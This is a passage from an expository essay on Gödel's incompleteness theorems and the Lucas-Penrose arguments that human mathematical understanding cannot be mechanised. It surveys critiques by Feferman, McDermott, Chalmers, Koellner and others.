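4. Let n equal k. Then A(k,k) is the same computation as C<sub>k</sub>(k).
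5. Suppose that this computation halts. Then A(k,k) halts, so by step 2, C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. But they are the same computation, which can't both halt and run forever. It therefore never halts.
6. "C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts" is thus a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence. A could establish it only by halting on (k,k), and A never halts on (k,k).

The steps are easier to follow with a crude A. Suppose A searches program q for a "halt" instruction. If there isn't one, A halts. Otherwise, it loops forever. This procedure is sound because a program with no halt instruction can never halt.

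Program k then searches program n for a halt instruction. It halts if it finds none and loops forever if it finds one. Program k contains a halt instruction, so it loops forever when we give it its own number. We can see this easily, but A can't establish it, because A recognises only programs that have no halt instruction.

We could add a line to A that makes it halt on (k,k). The new procedure would still be sound, and it would establish the truth that A did not. But it would be a different program with a different k, so it would fail to establish the corresponding truth about the new k.

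### If the procedure is unsound

The argument uses soundness only at step 5. Without it, C<sub>k</sub>(k) may halt. Suppose that A runs C<sub>q</sub>(n) for a million steps, then halts if C<sub>q</sub>(n) is still running and loops forever if it has finished. This A is unsound because it treats any computation still running after a million steps as one that never halts.

C<sub>k</sub>(k) simulates itself, one step at a time, for a million steps. Setup takes some steps first, and simulating each step takes at least one more, so the simulated copy is still running after a million steps. A(k,k) therefore halts, which signals that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. But C<sub>k</sub>(k) is the same computation as A(k,k), so it has halted too.

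Every procedure of this kind either misses a truth at (k,k) or endorses a falsehood there, but the derivation doesn't show which. It proves only that if A is sound, then C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. To conclude that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts, we also need some reason to believe that A is sound. The computer scientist Drew McDermott (1995), in *[STAR] Penrose is Wrong*, finds the derivation convincing and notes that we believe C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts because we believe that A is sound.

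### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel's own proof was about formal systems. He assigned a number to every formula and every proof in a system *F*, so that "*y* is the number of a proof in *F* of the formula numbered *x*" became a statement about numbers that a computer could check. He then constructed a sentence, G(F), that is equivalent to "no number is the number of a proof in *F* of G(F)". G(F) is a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence because it means that a search for such a proof will never halt.

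The first incompleteness theorem applies to any formal system *F* that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. It has two parts:

- If *F* is consistent, *F* does not prove G(F).
- If *F* is omega-consistent, which is a stronger condition, *F* does not prove the denial of G(F) either.

The proof of the first part is by contradiction. If *F* proved G(F), that proof would have a number. *F* could check the number and so prove that G(F) has a proof. This is the denial of G(F), so *F* would be inconsistent. A consistent *F* therefore has no proof of G(F), and since that is what G(F) states, G(F) is true.

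Penrose's derivation matches this first part. Given a formal system *F*, let A(q,n) search all the proofs in *F* and halt if it finds one showing that C<sub>q</sub>(n) never halts. Then C<sub>k</sub>(k) halts exactly when *F* proves that C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts. So the sentence "C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts" is true exactly when *F* doesn't prove it, which is the property that Gödel gave G(F).

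| Turing machines | Formal systems |
|---|---|
| Procedure A | System *F* |
| A halts on (q,n) | *F* proves that C<sub>q</sub>(n) never halts |
| A is sound | *F* is sound for Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, or equivalently, consistent |
| "C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts" | G(F) |
| A never halts on (k,k) | *F* does not prove G(F) |

The second part of the theorem, which Penrose doesn't need, shows that G(F) is undecidable in *F*, meaning that *F* can neither prove nor disprove it. The logician J. Barkley Rosser later found a different sentence that is undecidable in *F* provided only that *F* is consistent.

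The second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent *F* can't prove its own consistency. We can write "*F* is consistent" as a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence too, since it means that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in *F* never halts. The second theorem follows from the first. Detlefsen (1998) explains in *Gödel's theorems* that the key is to carry out the reasoning for the first theorem inside the formal system. That reasoning deals only with strings of symbols, which Gödel had turned into numbers, and *F* can prove things about numbers, so it can prove "if *F* is consistent, then G(F)". If *F* could also prove "*F* is consistent", it could combine the two to prove G(F), which the first theorem rules out for any consistent *F*.

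*F* can also prove the converse, that if G(F) is true, then *F* is consistent. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, so a system that cannot prove some sentence must be consistent. G(F) and the statement that *F* is consistent are therefore equivalent, and Penrose often treats them as the same sentence.

If a system did prove its own consistency, that would not show that it is consistent, because inconsistent systems prove their own consistency too. Mathematicians who want a proof that *F* is consistent have to look outside *F*. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of second-order arithmetic, which deals with sets of numbers as well as numbers. Second-order arithmetic proves that PA is consistent, but it can't prove its own consistency. Third-order arithmetic proves that second-order arithmetic is consistent, but it can't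 prove its own consistency either.

### Adding the missing sentence

Adding G(F) to *F* as a new axiom makes G(F) provable in one line. If *F* is sound, G(F) is true, so the new system is also sound. But it is still a formal system, so it has its own Gödel sentence, and adding that one produces another system with the same limitation.

| System | Axioms | A truth it misses |
|---|---|---|
| F | The original ones | G(F) |
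| F<sub>1</sub> | F and G(F) | G(F<sub>1</sub>) |
| F<sub>2</sub> | F<sub>1</sub> and G(F<sub>1</sub>) | G(F<sub>2</sub>) |
| … | … | … |
| F<sub>ω</sub> | All the axioms of F, F<sub>1</sub>, F<sub>2</sub> and so on | G(F<sub>ω</sub>) |
| F<sub>ω+1</sub> | F<sub>ω</sub> and G(F<sub>ω</sub>) | G(F<sub>ω+1</sub>) |

Adding infinitely many Gödel sentences at once doesn't help. A simple program can print the new axioms of F<sub>ω</sub> one after another, so F<sub>ω</sub> is still a formal system and the theorem still applies to it. The subscript ω (omega) is the first infinite ordinal. Ordinals are numbers for positions in a sequence, and they continue past the finite ones to ω, ω + 1, ω + 2, and eventually ω + ω and beyond.

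In 1939, Turing proved that if we start this process from PA and continue it through all the ordinals that a program can describe, every true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence becomes provable at some stage. This seems to give a machine a way to prove them all.

Infinite stages are difficult because a machine needs a program to determine which axioms belong to them. Many different programs describe the same ordinal, and no mechanical test can always distinguish programs that describe an ordinal from those that only appear to. For any true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, Turing could write a program that led to a system proving it, but we would have to know that the sentence was true to know that the program described an ordinal. Feferman, who extended Turing's results in 1962, agrees with Penrose that repeatedly adding Gödel sentences gives us no mechanical procedure for establishing Π<sub>1</sub> truths.

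### Errors in *Shadows of the Mind*

Feferman found several technical errors in Penrose's account of the theorem. In one passage, Penrose wrote that if *F* is consistent, it stays consistent when we add either its Gödel sentence, G(F), or the denial of G(F). He was right about the denial. *F* doesn't prove G(F), so adding the denial can't produce a contradiction.

It is wrong about G(F), because adding G(F) to a consistent system can make the system inconsistent. Feferman gave a counterexample. Let *F* be PA together with the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". By the reasoning just given, *F* is consistent. G(F) is equivalent to the statement that *F* is consistent. Since *F* includes PA, adding this statement gives a system that proves PA is consistent, which contradicts the false axiom. To be sure that adding G(F) is safe, we need to know that *F* never proves that a computation halts when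 it runs forever. Soundness guarantees this, but consistency alone doesn't.

The same odd system is consistent but not omega-consistent. For each number in turn, it proves that this number is not the number of a proof of 0 = 1 in PA, but it also proves that some number is. This is not a contradiction, because no single proof in the system covers all the numbers at once. A system is omega-consistent if, for any property, it never proves of each number separately that the number lacks the property while also proving that some number has it.

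In the first two printings of *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose said that the statement "*F* is omega-consistent", which he wrote as Ω(F), was a Π<sub>1</sub> sentence. Feferman pointed out that it has the more complicated form "for every *x* there is a *y* such that for every *z*…", and we can't restate it as the claim that one computation never halts. He also noticed that Penrose used "sound" sometimes for a system that proves no false Π<sub>1</sub> sentences and sometimes for one that proves no false statements of arithmetic.

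Penrose (1996) accepted these corrections. He explained that he had thought Gödel's original sentence was equivalent to omega-consistency, when the sentence only follows from it. In later printings he replaced Ω(F) with G(F), and he said his Gödelian arguments needed only the weaker kind of soundness. Feferman considered the errors a sign of careless scholarship but didn't think they undermined Penrose's case by themselves. That seems right, since the six-step derivation doesn't use omega-consistency.

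### What the theorem says about machines

For every sound mechanical procedure A that establishes Π<sub>1</sub> sentences, there is a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence that A does not establish. We can work out this sentence from A's program. So no machine can print all the true Π<sub>1</sub> sentences without printing any false ones.

Each sound machine has some truth it cannot prove, but these truths differ between machines, and we can always build another sound machine that has the unproved truth as an axiom. The theorem therefore does not show that some truth is beyond every machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* similarly notes that formal proof is always proof in some particular system.

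A machine can also follow Gödel's reasoning. A program could take the code of any procedure A, calculate k and print "if A is sound, then C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts". A consistent *F* even proves the corresponding statement about itself and lacks only a proof that the "if" part is true.

The theorem also does not require machines to be sound. McDermott points out that he could write a program that responds to any statement P by printing "P and not-P". An unsound procedure may accept the sentence about its own C<sub>k</sub>(k), but then the sentence is false.

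A machine can't escape the theorem by changing its own axioms. Suppose a computer adds the Gödel sentence of its current system to its axioms every night, with no outside help. It is still running one fixed program, so if everything it ever proves is true, there is a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence that it will never prove.

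## From the theorem to the mind: Lucas and Penrose's first argument

Gödel's theorem is about formal systems and machines, so drawing a conclusion about people from it also requires a premise about what people can know. The Oxford philosopher John Lucas and later Penrose, both less cautious than Gödel himself, thought they had a premise that refuted mechanism, the thesis that everything an idealised human mathematician could prove is also the output of some Turing machine. An idealised mathematician never dies, gets tired or runs out of paper.

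### Gödel's disjunction

In a lecture on Boxing Day 1951, Gödel argued that at least one of these claims must be true:

- The human mind, even within pure mathematics, infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine.
- Some mathematical problems are absolutely unsolvable, meaning that no proof a human mind could conceive would settle them.

Calling a problem absolutely unsolvable is a much stronger claim than saying that a particular formal system can't decide it. For example, Peano arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but mathematicians can prove it in second-order arithmetic.

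Peter Koellner sets out the reasoning in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*. Let K be all the statements of arithmetic that an idealised mathematician could prove, and assume that they are all true. Suppose that mechanism is right, so that some machine prints exactly the statements in K. This machine is sound, so by Gödel's theorem there is a true sentence that it never prints. The idealised mathematician could not prove that sentence, because it would then be in K and the machine would print it. The mathematician could not disprove it either, because it is true and K contains only truths. So if mechanism is right, some problem is absolutely unsolvable. Unsolvable problems could also exist even if mechanism is wrong.

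Gödel thought that both possibilities were a problem for materialists. If the mind surpasses every machine, he argued, its workings can't be reduced to the brain's, because the brain seems to be a finite machine made of neurons. If there are unsolvable problems, mathematics can't be our own creation, because creators know everything about what they create. Both steps are doubtful. Penrose accepts that the mind surpasses machines but concludes that the brain's physics is not computable. And whoever invented chess created the game without knowing whether White can always force a win.

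Gödel believed that the mind surpasses machines and that no problem is absolutely unsolvable, but he didn't claim to have proved this. He accepted that some machine might equal human mathematical ability. In that case, people could never know with mathematical certainty that everything the machine printed was true, and the mind would be a machine "unable to completely understand its own functioning".

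### Lucas's contest

In *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, Lucas (1961) tried to prove that mechanism is false. He presented his argument as a game. The mechanist first describes a particular machine that is supposed to be equivalent to Lucas's mind. Lucas then works out the corresponding formal system and constructs its Gödel sentence. The machine can't produce this sentence, but Lucas can see that it is true, so the machine is not equivalent to his mind.

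The mechanist may then add this sentence to the machine's axioms, or build in a rule that keeps adding Gödel sentences forever. But each change produces a different machine with its own Gödel sentence, and Lucas replies by citing that sentence.

Turing had pointed out in 1950 that a person can outdo only one machine at a time in this way, and that some other machine could always answer the question. Lucas replied that he didn't claim to be better than all machines. According to mechanism, one particular machine can do everything his mind can, so he only has to find a fault in each machine that somebody proposes. This is a good reply to Turing, provided that Lucas can always find the fault.

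It isn't obvious that he can, because as the game continues he has to name larger and larger infinite ordinals, and no mechanical rule produces names for all of them. Lucas (2003), in *The Gödelian Argument*, admitted this but was confident that mathematicians would invent new names whenever they ran out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, the philosopher David Lewis objected that Lucas had not shown he could produce every sentence that his method would justify. Lucas replied that he needed only one sentence that he could prove and the machine couldn't. But if a machine were equivalent to him, he couldn't prove its Gödel sentence either.

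Whiteley (1962), in *Minds, Machines and Godel*, compared the argument to a "logical conjuring-trick" and applied the same reasoning to Lucas, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. If he is consistent, he can't assert it, so it is true, and everyone else can say so. But nobody would conclude that everyone else has a kind of mind Lucas lacks.

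Penrose dismissed similar sentences about himself as too much like "This sentence is false", which leads to paradox. He has a point, since a Gödel sentence is an ordinary statement about numbers, while Whiteley's depends on what counts as asserting something. Still, Whiteley's example shows that a thinker who cannot assert a truth that is obvious to others is not necessarily inferior to them.

Lucas thought that a sufficiently complicated device might begin to have a mind of its own, but that it would then no longer be a machine in his sense. The encyclopedia describes his argument as a threat to "strong artificial intelligence", which there refers to machines with the same cognitive abilities as people, not to Searle's claim about programs and minds.

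### What Penrose's first argument proves

Penrose applied similar reasoning to the whole community of mathematicians. Suppose that all their methods for establishing that computations never halt amount to a single algorithm A, and that they know A is sound. They can then work out that the computation C<sub>k</sub>(k) never halts, a fact that A can't establish. So A does not include all their methods. Penrose concluded that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm" to find out what is true.

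Many of his critics grant this. Nine commentators reviewed *Shadows of the Mind* for the journal *Psyche*, and Penrose noted that none of them disputed this conclusion. Chalmers wrote that it seems correct, and McDermott considered it correct but harmless to AI research. Gödel had said in 1951 that if someone perceives a set of axioms to be correct, those axioms can't contain all the mathematics that person can know.

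The critics can agree and still defend mechanism because of the word "knowably". Mathematicians might use an unsound algorithm, or a sound one that they can't recognise as sound. Penrose accepted that both were logically possible but thought them implausible, and his case against mechanism depends on ruling them out.

### Knowing that a system is consistent

When Lucas first explained his argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in a bar in Princeton, Putnam objected that Lucas would need to know that the machine was consistent. Gödel's theorem shows only that if a system is consistent, then its Gödel sentence is true. The machine can prove this conditional too, so Lucas has no advantage over it unless he also knows that it is consistent.

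Lucas does know that some systems are consistent. The logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic (PA) is consistent, using a principle that goes beyond PA. But such a proof is only as reliable as the principles it uses. Lucas can examine PA using principles from outside it, but any principle he used to check all of his own would itself be one of them.

Finding out whether a system is consistent can also be as hard as solving an open problem in mathematics. Suppose the mechanist proposes a machine whose axioms are those of PA plus Goldbach's conjecture. If the conjecture is true, all the axioms are true and the system is consistent. If some even number is an exception, a finite check of every pair of smaller primes can be written out as a proof in PA, so the system is inconsistent. Lucas therefore can't tell whether this system is consistent without settling Goldbach's conjecture.

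Koellner gives a similar example with the Riemann hypothesis, which was unproved when he wrote in 2018. Anyone who could always tell whether a formal system was consistent could settle every Π<sub>1</sub> sentence, which no machine can do. An argument that starts by assuming people have this ability therefore assumes its conclusion. Cheng (2019), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument*, adds that there is a mechanical method for writing down a truth that a given consistent machine can't prove, but none for telling which machines are consistent.

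Lucas's best reply, from a 1996 talk, is modelled on the two public examinations that Oxford students take. In the first, he asks the mechanist whether the proposed machine is consistent. If the mechanist can't vouch for its consistency, the machine fails, because an inconsistent machine would affirm that 2 + 2 = 5 as readily as 2 + 2 = 4, and no mind is like that. If the mechanist does vouch for it, Lucas can infer that the machine's Gödel sentence is true. The machine can't produce this sentence, so it fails the second examination.

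But Lucas now relies on the mechanist to tell him that the machine is consistent. If we gave the machine the same assurance as a new premise, it could derive the Gödel sentence too. Lucas would say that this makes it a different machine, but he is no longer relying only on his own resources either. Chalmers makes a related point about evidence from the senses, such as a study of one's own brain. A system could learn from such outside evidence that it is consistent, and a contradiction would arise only if it could establish this entirely by itself. The mechanist might also not know whether the machine is consistent, in which case neither side has won.

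### Inconsistent and fallible mathematicians

Putnam also suggested that people might be inconsistent machines, in which case Lucas could not use their Gödel sentences against them. Lucas replied that people contradict themselves only by mistake and try to correct the mistake when they notice it, whereas an inconsistent machine would assert anything. He also considered a machine that rejects the longer of two proofs whenever they contradict each other. He thought this was not reasoning, because the machine would accept a form of argument on one occasion and reject it on another just to avoid a contradiction.

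But an inconsistent reasoner need not assert everything. At the end of the 19th century, the logician Gottlob Frege tried to derive arithmetic from a theory that Bertrand Russell found to be inconsistent. In ordinary logic, Frege's axioms implied that 2 + 2 = 5, and an idealised mathematician who drew every possible conclusion would have reached it. Frege never asserted it, because he drew only the conclusions that interested him. Computers can be selective too. McDermott describes a program that contradicts itself on every subject except whether the earth is flat, about which it always gives the right answer.

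McDermott's main evidence against Penrose is that mathematicians make mistakes. In 1879, Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. The theorem is true, but Kempe's proof contained an error, which Percy Heawood first exposed in print in 1890. McDermott sees no reason to think that any other period has been free of such errors. A program that reasoned as mathematicians do would therefore make mistakes too, and Gödel's theorem places no limit on what an unsound program can print.

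Penrose replied that such errors are correctable. Kempe's attempt supplied an important part of the proof that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976. Penrose's argument concerns what mathematicians can establish in principle, by a standard he calls "unassailable". Individuals often fall short of this standard, but given enough time they can normally tell whether an argument meets it. He also warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, most of science would collapse with it.

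McDermott asked how anyone could identify the unassailable results. Publication in a good journal isn't enough, and some published errors have gone unnoticed for more than a century. The standard for identifying them can't be a formal system, because Gödel's theorem would then apply to it. It would have to be informal but guaranteed to be accurate, and McDermott didn't see how that was possible. Penrose answered that it is impossible only if the guarantee has to be computational. He argued that this conflict forces us to accept that mathematical understanding goes beyond computation.

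However, people might be computers even if the ideal they aim at is noncomputable. Penrose considers this possibility and asks how such people could get so close to the ideal. But a computer can approximate something it can't compute exactly. For example, a program could run a computation for a million steps and classify it as never halting if it is still running. This program would often be right, and a cleverer one could be right more often. Mathematicians' impressive but imperfect record is what we would expect from a very good program of this kind, so it doesn't show that they have access to anything noncomputable.

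Penrose also tried to filter out the errors. He imagined simulating every possible version of a robot mathematician and its surroundings, and accepting only what the great majority of them regarded as unassailable. McDermott objected that mathematicians depend on colleagues, and perhaps on a childhood teacher, so the simulation might have to include billions of universes. We would then have no reason to be sure that the majority was always right. Penrose answered that errors could save mechanism only if they somehow escaped every computable filter. Gödel's theorem gives a similar result for any set of trusted methods, which makes this less strange than it sounds. If we could prove that a filter let through only truths, it would not let through everything that we could prove.

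Chalmers preferred not to rely on human error. If Penrose's only mistake were to assume that we are sound, then no sound system could match our ability in arithmetic, and we would need to be unsound to see that Gödel sentences are true. Chalmers found this very implausible. He therefore granted that mathematicians are sound underneath, and argued that they could still be following a sound algorithm without being able to tell that it is sound.

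### An algorithm too complicated to check

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf objected in 1967 that Lucas would need to understand a machine very well to construct its Gödel sentence, and that any machine equivalent to a human mind might be far too complicated for that. Lucas replied that he could get help from all the world's mathematicians, as the philosopher Michael Dummett had suggested to him, and from computers.

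Help would make it easier to write down the machine's Gödel sentence, since a program can do that for any machine. But Lucas also has to know that the sentence is true. If the machine can prove everything that all the world's mathematicians could ever prove, they cannot prove that it is consistent, even by working together.

Penrose thought that mathematicians could see that their own algorithm was sound. He pictured it as a list of axioms and rules of inference. Mathematicians would recognise each axiom as true, and they would hardly rely on rules they considered dubious. If the axioms are true and the rules never lead from truth to falsehood, the system is sound.

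Chalmers objected that an algorithm need not be divided into axioms and rules. It might be a simulation of an entire brain that takes a statement as input, runs for a long time and outputs "yes" or "no". The logician William Craig proved a result that lets us find an equivalent system of axioms and rules. But a single "rule" in that system might be as complicated as the original simulation, so we couldn't tell by looking at it whether it was valid. Artificial neural networks don't divide into axioms and rules either. Penrose wanted to prove that no computation of any kind could simulate the brain, so he had to rule out programs like these too.

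I think the most damaging objection to Penrose's first argument is that mathematicians may be following an algorithm they cannot know. He replied that they are "really doing what they think they are doing", not blindly following some unfathomable algorithm, so their methods ought to be knowable. But they could be doing both. A mathematician may be thinking about prime numbers, just as she believes, and be able to explain her proof, while a program she knows nothing about accurately describes how her neurons produced it.

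Penrose also asked where an unknowable algorithm could have come from. It would have to deal with questions beyond Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axioms for nearly all of mathematics, because mathematicians who trust those axioms also accept the corresponding Gödel sentence. Such questions made no difference to whether our remote ancestors survived, so he thought natural selection could hardly have produced an algorithm for answering them. He proposed that natural selection had instead favoured a general, non-computational ability to understand, which people later applied to mathematics.

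This explanation would work just as well if the general ability were computational. Understanding how to trap an animal or settle a quarrel was useful to our ancestors whether or not a Turing machine could simulate it, and a computational ability could also have turned out to be useful in set theory. To show that selection favoured something noncomputational, Penrose would need an independent reason to think that understanding is noncomputational, which the Gödel argument was supposed to provide. He called an algorithm of this kind "a very far-fetched possibility" but conceded that it was not illogical.

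### Being a machine without knowing which one

Perhaps somebody could repair these arguments with a cleverer use of the same assumptions. Koellner explains why this won't work. He uses a formal system called EA<sub>T</sub>, which consists of the axioms of PA, standard axioms about truth, and axioms about K, the statements that an idealised mind can prove. The basic axioms about K are:

1. The mind knows every truth of elementary logic.
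2. If the mind knows A, and knows that A implies B, then it knows B.
3. Whatever the mind knows is true.
4. If the mind knows something, it knows that it knows it.

The mind also knows all of these axioms. This is an extremely generous description of a mathematician, since most truths of logic have more symbols than there are particles in the observable universe. Koellner is generous on purpose, because the more Lucas and Penrose can assume about the mind, the easier it should be for them to show that it surpasses every machine. If they still can't, they can't blame the failure on him for underestimating people.

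The logician William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within this system in 1986. Koellner concludes that Gödel was right, at least in this sense, to call it a mathematically established fact. Reinhardt also distinguished three versions of mechanism, and he and Timothy Carlson found out which of them are consistent with the axioms:

| Claim | Consistent with the axioms? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
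| Some machine prints exactly what the mind can prove | Yes | Reinhardt |
| The mind knows that some machine does this | Yes | Carlson |
| There is a particular machine that the mind knows does this | No | Reinhardt |

The reason for the "no" resembles Penrose's first argument. Suppose the mind knew that it was equivalent to a particular machine M. It also knows that everything it can prove is true, so it would know that everything M prints is true. It could then conclude that M is consistent. But M can't prove this, so the mind could prove something M can't, and the two would not be equivalent.

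This reasoning fails if the mind knows only that it is some machine. A woman running a raffle can know that somebody holds the winning ticket without knowing who. Similarly, a mind could know that it was a machine without knowing which one, so it wouldn't know which machine's consistency to assert. Koellner suspects that people who thought they had refuted mechanism may have overlooked this difference.

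Reinhardt proved that the axioms of EA<sub>T</sub> are consistent with mechanism, the claim that the mind is a machine, so no argument from these axioms can refute it. In 2000, Carlson proved the stronger result that a mind could even know that mechanism was true of it.

The axioms don't prove mechanism either. A mind that knew every truth of arithmetic would satisfy them all, and no machine could match it. Cheng reports a consensus among logicians that Gödel's argument for the disjunction is conclusive, but that there is no compelling evidence for or against either disjunct.

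Lucas or Penrose could still try stronger assumptions. Koellner believes that EA<sub>T</sub> covers everything they explicitly assume in the arguments discussed so far, but not the second argument in *Shadows of the Mind*, which requires a more powerful notion of truth.

### A proof of consistency inside arithmetic

In *Provability of Consistency*, the logician Sergei Artemov (2026) disputes the Lucas-Penrose argument on different grounds. He claims that PA can prove its own consistency after all, and that machines therefore don't have the limitation Lucas and Penrose attributed to them.

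His method deals with one proof at a time. It begins with any correct proof in PA and goes through these steps:

1. The proof has finitely many lines, so there is a limit to how complex the formulas in it are.
2. PA can define truth for all formulas up to that level of complexity, although it can't define truth for all formulas at once.
3. Using this definition, PA can prove that every line of the proof is true. The statement 0 = 1 is not true, so it isn't one of the lines.

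A computer program can carry out this reasoning. Given any number *n*, it writes a PA proof that *n* is not the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. PA can also prove that the program always succeeds. Artemov calls the program together with this proof of its success a selector proof, because the program selects the right proof for each number.

The usual consistency formula is a single statement that no number is the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. Artemov agrees that PA can't prove this. But PA can prove that, for every *n*, there is a PA proof that *n* is not such a code number. To move from "there is a proof for every *n*" to "it is true for every *n*", PA would have to prove that proofs of this kind always have true conclusions, and it can't.

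Artemov argues that the usual formula claims more than consistency does. PA's axioms allow unintended interpretations that include extra, "non-standard" numbers. The formula covers these numbers too, although none of them is the code number of a real proof. This doesn't help against Lucas and Penrose, who are talking about the ordinary numbers. For ordinary numbers, the formula means that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA will never end. It is a true Π<sub>1</sub> sentence that PA can't prove, and their argument needs only one such sentence.

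Artemov points out that there is also a trivial way to build a selector. Given *n*, a program checks whether *n* is the code number of a proof of 0 = 1. If it isn't, the program writes out the check as a proof. If it is, PA is inconsistent and can prove anything, so the program derives the desired statement from the contradiction. PA can prove that this program always succeeds too, but nobody would trust PA more because of it. Artemov excludes this program because it doesn't come from a genuine argument for consistency, as his own does. He adds that the traditional approach also needs people to judge which formulas express consistency. This is a reasonable defence of his definition, but it doesn't make the usual consistency formula provable.

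Selector proofs may still be useful in software that checks its own reasoning one proof at a time. But Putnam has a much better objection to Lucas. He grants that the machine can't prove its Gödel sentence and asks how Lucas knows the sentence is true.

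## Penrose's second argument and the paradox it meets

Mechanists can answer Penrose's first argument by saying that mathematicians may follow a sound algorithm that is too complicated for them to recognise as sound. In *Shadows of the Mind*, Penrose tried to block this reply with a second argument, in which a mathematician supposes that a formal system describes her own reasoning and derives a contradiction. Because she already trusts her reasoning, she does not have to examine the system to see that it is sound.

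Cheng considers this the most sophisticated and promising of the arguments against mechanism. Penrose placed it late in a long chapter and summarised it in an imaginary dialogue with a robot mathematician. Chalmers was the only one of the nine commentators in *Psyche* to discuss it in detail, which surprised Penrose.

### The argument from "I am F"

"I am F" is short for the claim that the formal system F captures every method of mathematical proof that people could use in principle. F′ is the system F with "I am F" as an extra axiom. A mathematician who comes across F can reason as follows:

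1. Suppose that I am F.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so F is sound.
3. On this supposition, the extra axiom of F′ is true. Adding a truth to a sound system gives another sound system, so F′ is sound.
4. By Gödel's theorem, G(F′) is therefore true, and F′ doesn't prove it.
5. I have now established that if I am F, then G(F′) is true.
6. If I am F, then F proves everything I can establish, including the conditional in step 5. F′ also has "I am F" as an axiom, so it can combine the two and prove G(F′).
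7. Steps 4 and 6 contradict each other, so I am not F.

The reasoning doesn't depend on which system F is, so Penrose concluded that no formal system captures human mathematical reasoning.

Step 6 is the new idea. Because Penrose puts "I am F" into the system itself, F′ proves its own Gödel sentence. If the supposition led only to G(F), the Gödel sentence of the smaller system, F′ could prove it without any contradiction. Daryl McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, points out that F′ is also useful for describing somebody who might learn from brain research that F describes her reasoning, since F′ includes this new knowledge and F might not.

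Chalmers stated the argument with a stronger assumption, "I know that I am F". From this version, we can conclude only that nobody could know that she is F. That would still be striking, because we could never discover our own algorithm by studying the brain. But it does not refute mechanism, because a person could be F without knowing it. Reinhardt had already proved something similar about idealised minds.

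Penrose replied that he needed only to suppose "I am F". Step 5 is a conditional, and people can establish conditionals without knowing whether the "if" part is true. A detective can work out that if the butler did it, he must have had a key, before she knows who did it. If this version of the argument is valid, a mathematician can't be F, even unknowingly.

Chalmers found none of the obvious flaws of the earlier Gödelian arguments in Penrose's second argument. But he thought it seemed to reach its conclusion by magic, and that one was tempted to ask why F couldn't go through the same reasoning.

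### A contradiction with no machine in it

In step 2, the mathematician asserts that her own methods are sound. Largely through discussions with McCullough, Chalmers came to think the argument went wrong here. He adapted a result by the logician Martin Löb to show that a reasoner who trusts herself in this way contradicts herself even if she isn't a machine.

The reasoner in his derivation can do Peano arithmetic and make statements about her own beliefs. B(A) means she believes A, in the sense that she would assert it as unassailable. "False" stands for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. The arrow → means "implies", and ↔ means "exactly when". Line 1 is a rule about what she can assert, and she can assert every other line herself.

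| Line | Statement | In her words | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If she can assert A, she can assert B(A) | Whatever I can assert, I can also assert that I believe | Assumption |
| 2 | B(A<sub>1</sub>) and B(A<sub>1</sub> → A<sub>2</sub>) → B(A<sub>2</sub>) | If I believe one thing, and that it implies another, I believe the other | Assumption |
| 3 | B(A) → B(B(A)) | If I believe something, I believe that I believe it | Assumption |
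| 4 | not B(false) | I don't believe a contradiction | Assumption |
| 5 | G ↔ not B(G) | G is true exactly when I don't believe it | Gödel's construction |
| 6 | B(G) → B(not B(G)) | If I believe G, I believe that I don't believe it | 1, 2, 5 |
| 7 | B(G) → B(B(G)) | If I believe G, I believe that I do believe it | 3 |
| 8 | B(G) → B(false) | So if I believe G, I believe a contradiction | 2, 6, 7 |
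| 9 | B(false) → B(G) | If I believe a contradiction, I believe everything, including G | 1, 2 |
| 10 | G ↔ not B(false) | So G is true exactly when I don't believe a contradiction | 5, 8, 9 |
| 11 | B(G) | I don't believe a contradiction, so G is true, and I believe it | 1, 4, 10 |
| 12 | B(false) | So I believe a contradiction | 8, 11 |

Line 12 contradicts line 4. Arithmetic is enough to construct the sentence G in line 5, though it may look like a trick. We can define a function that takes the code number of any formula with a blank and returns the code number of the sentence made by filling the blank with that number. Chalmers applied this function to the formula for "I do not believe the sentence that this function gives for __", and the result is G.

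Neither F nor an algorithm appears in the table, so the contradiction can't be evidence against mechanism. Penrose supposed that he was F, reached a contradiction and concluded that the supposition was false. But his other assumptions about mathematicians lead to a contradiction without it. Similarly, if a company's books already don't balance, and they still don't balance after someone adds a disputed invoice, that is no evidence that the invoice is false.

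Chalmers blamed line 4. He concluded that we may well be sound, but that we can't know it unassailably.

Someone could try to keep line 4 and reject line 2 or line 3, but this wouldn't save Penrose, because he assumes more than line 4. Step 2 of his argument requires the mathematician to trust that her proofs lead only to truths, so she has to accept "if I believe A, then A" for every statement A. With that principle, she needs only lines 1 and 5 to contradict herself:

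- If she believes G, then G is true, so by line 5 she doesn't believe it. She therefore doesn't believe G.
- By line 5, this means that G is true. She has now proved G, so by line 1 she believes it.

In *Penrose's New Argument and Paradox*, Stern traces this result to the logicians John Myhill and Richard Montague, who published it in the early 1960s. In *Gödel, Mechanism, Paradox*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz calls a version of the result that concerns knowledge one of the toughest paradoxes he knows. He suspects that our concept of mathematical knowledge is slightly inconsistent, which does no harm in most conversations but makes the concept a poor foundation for a proof about the mind.

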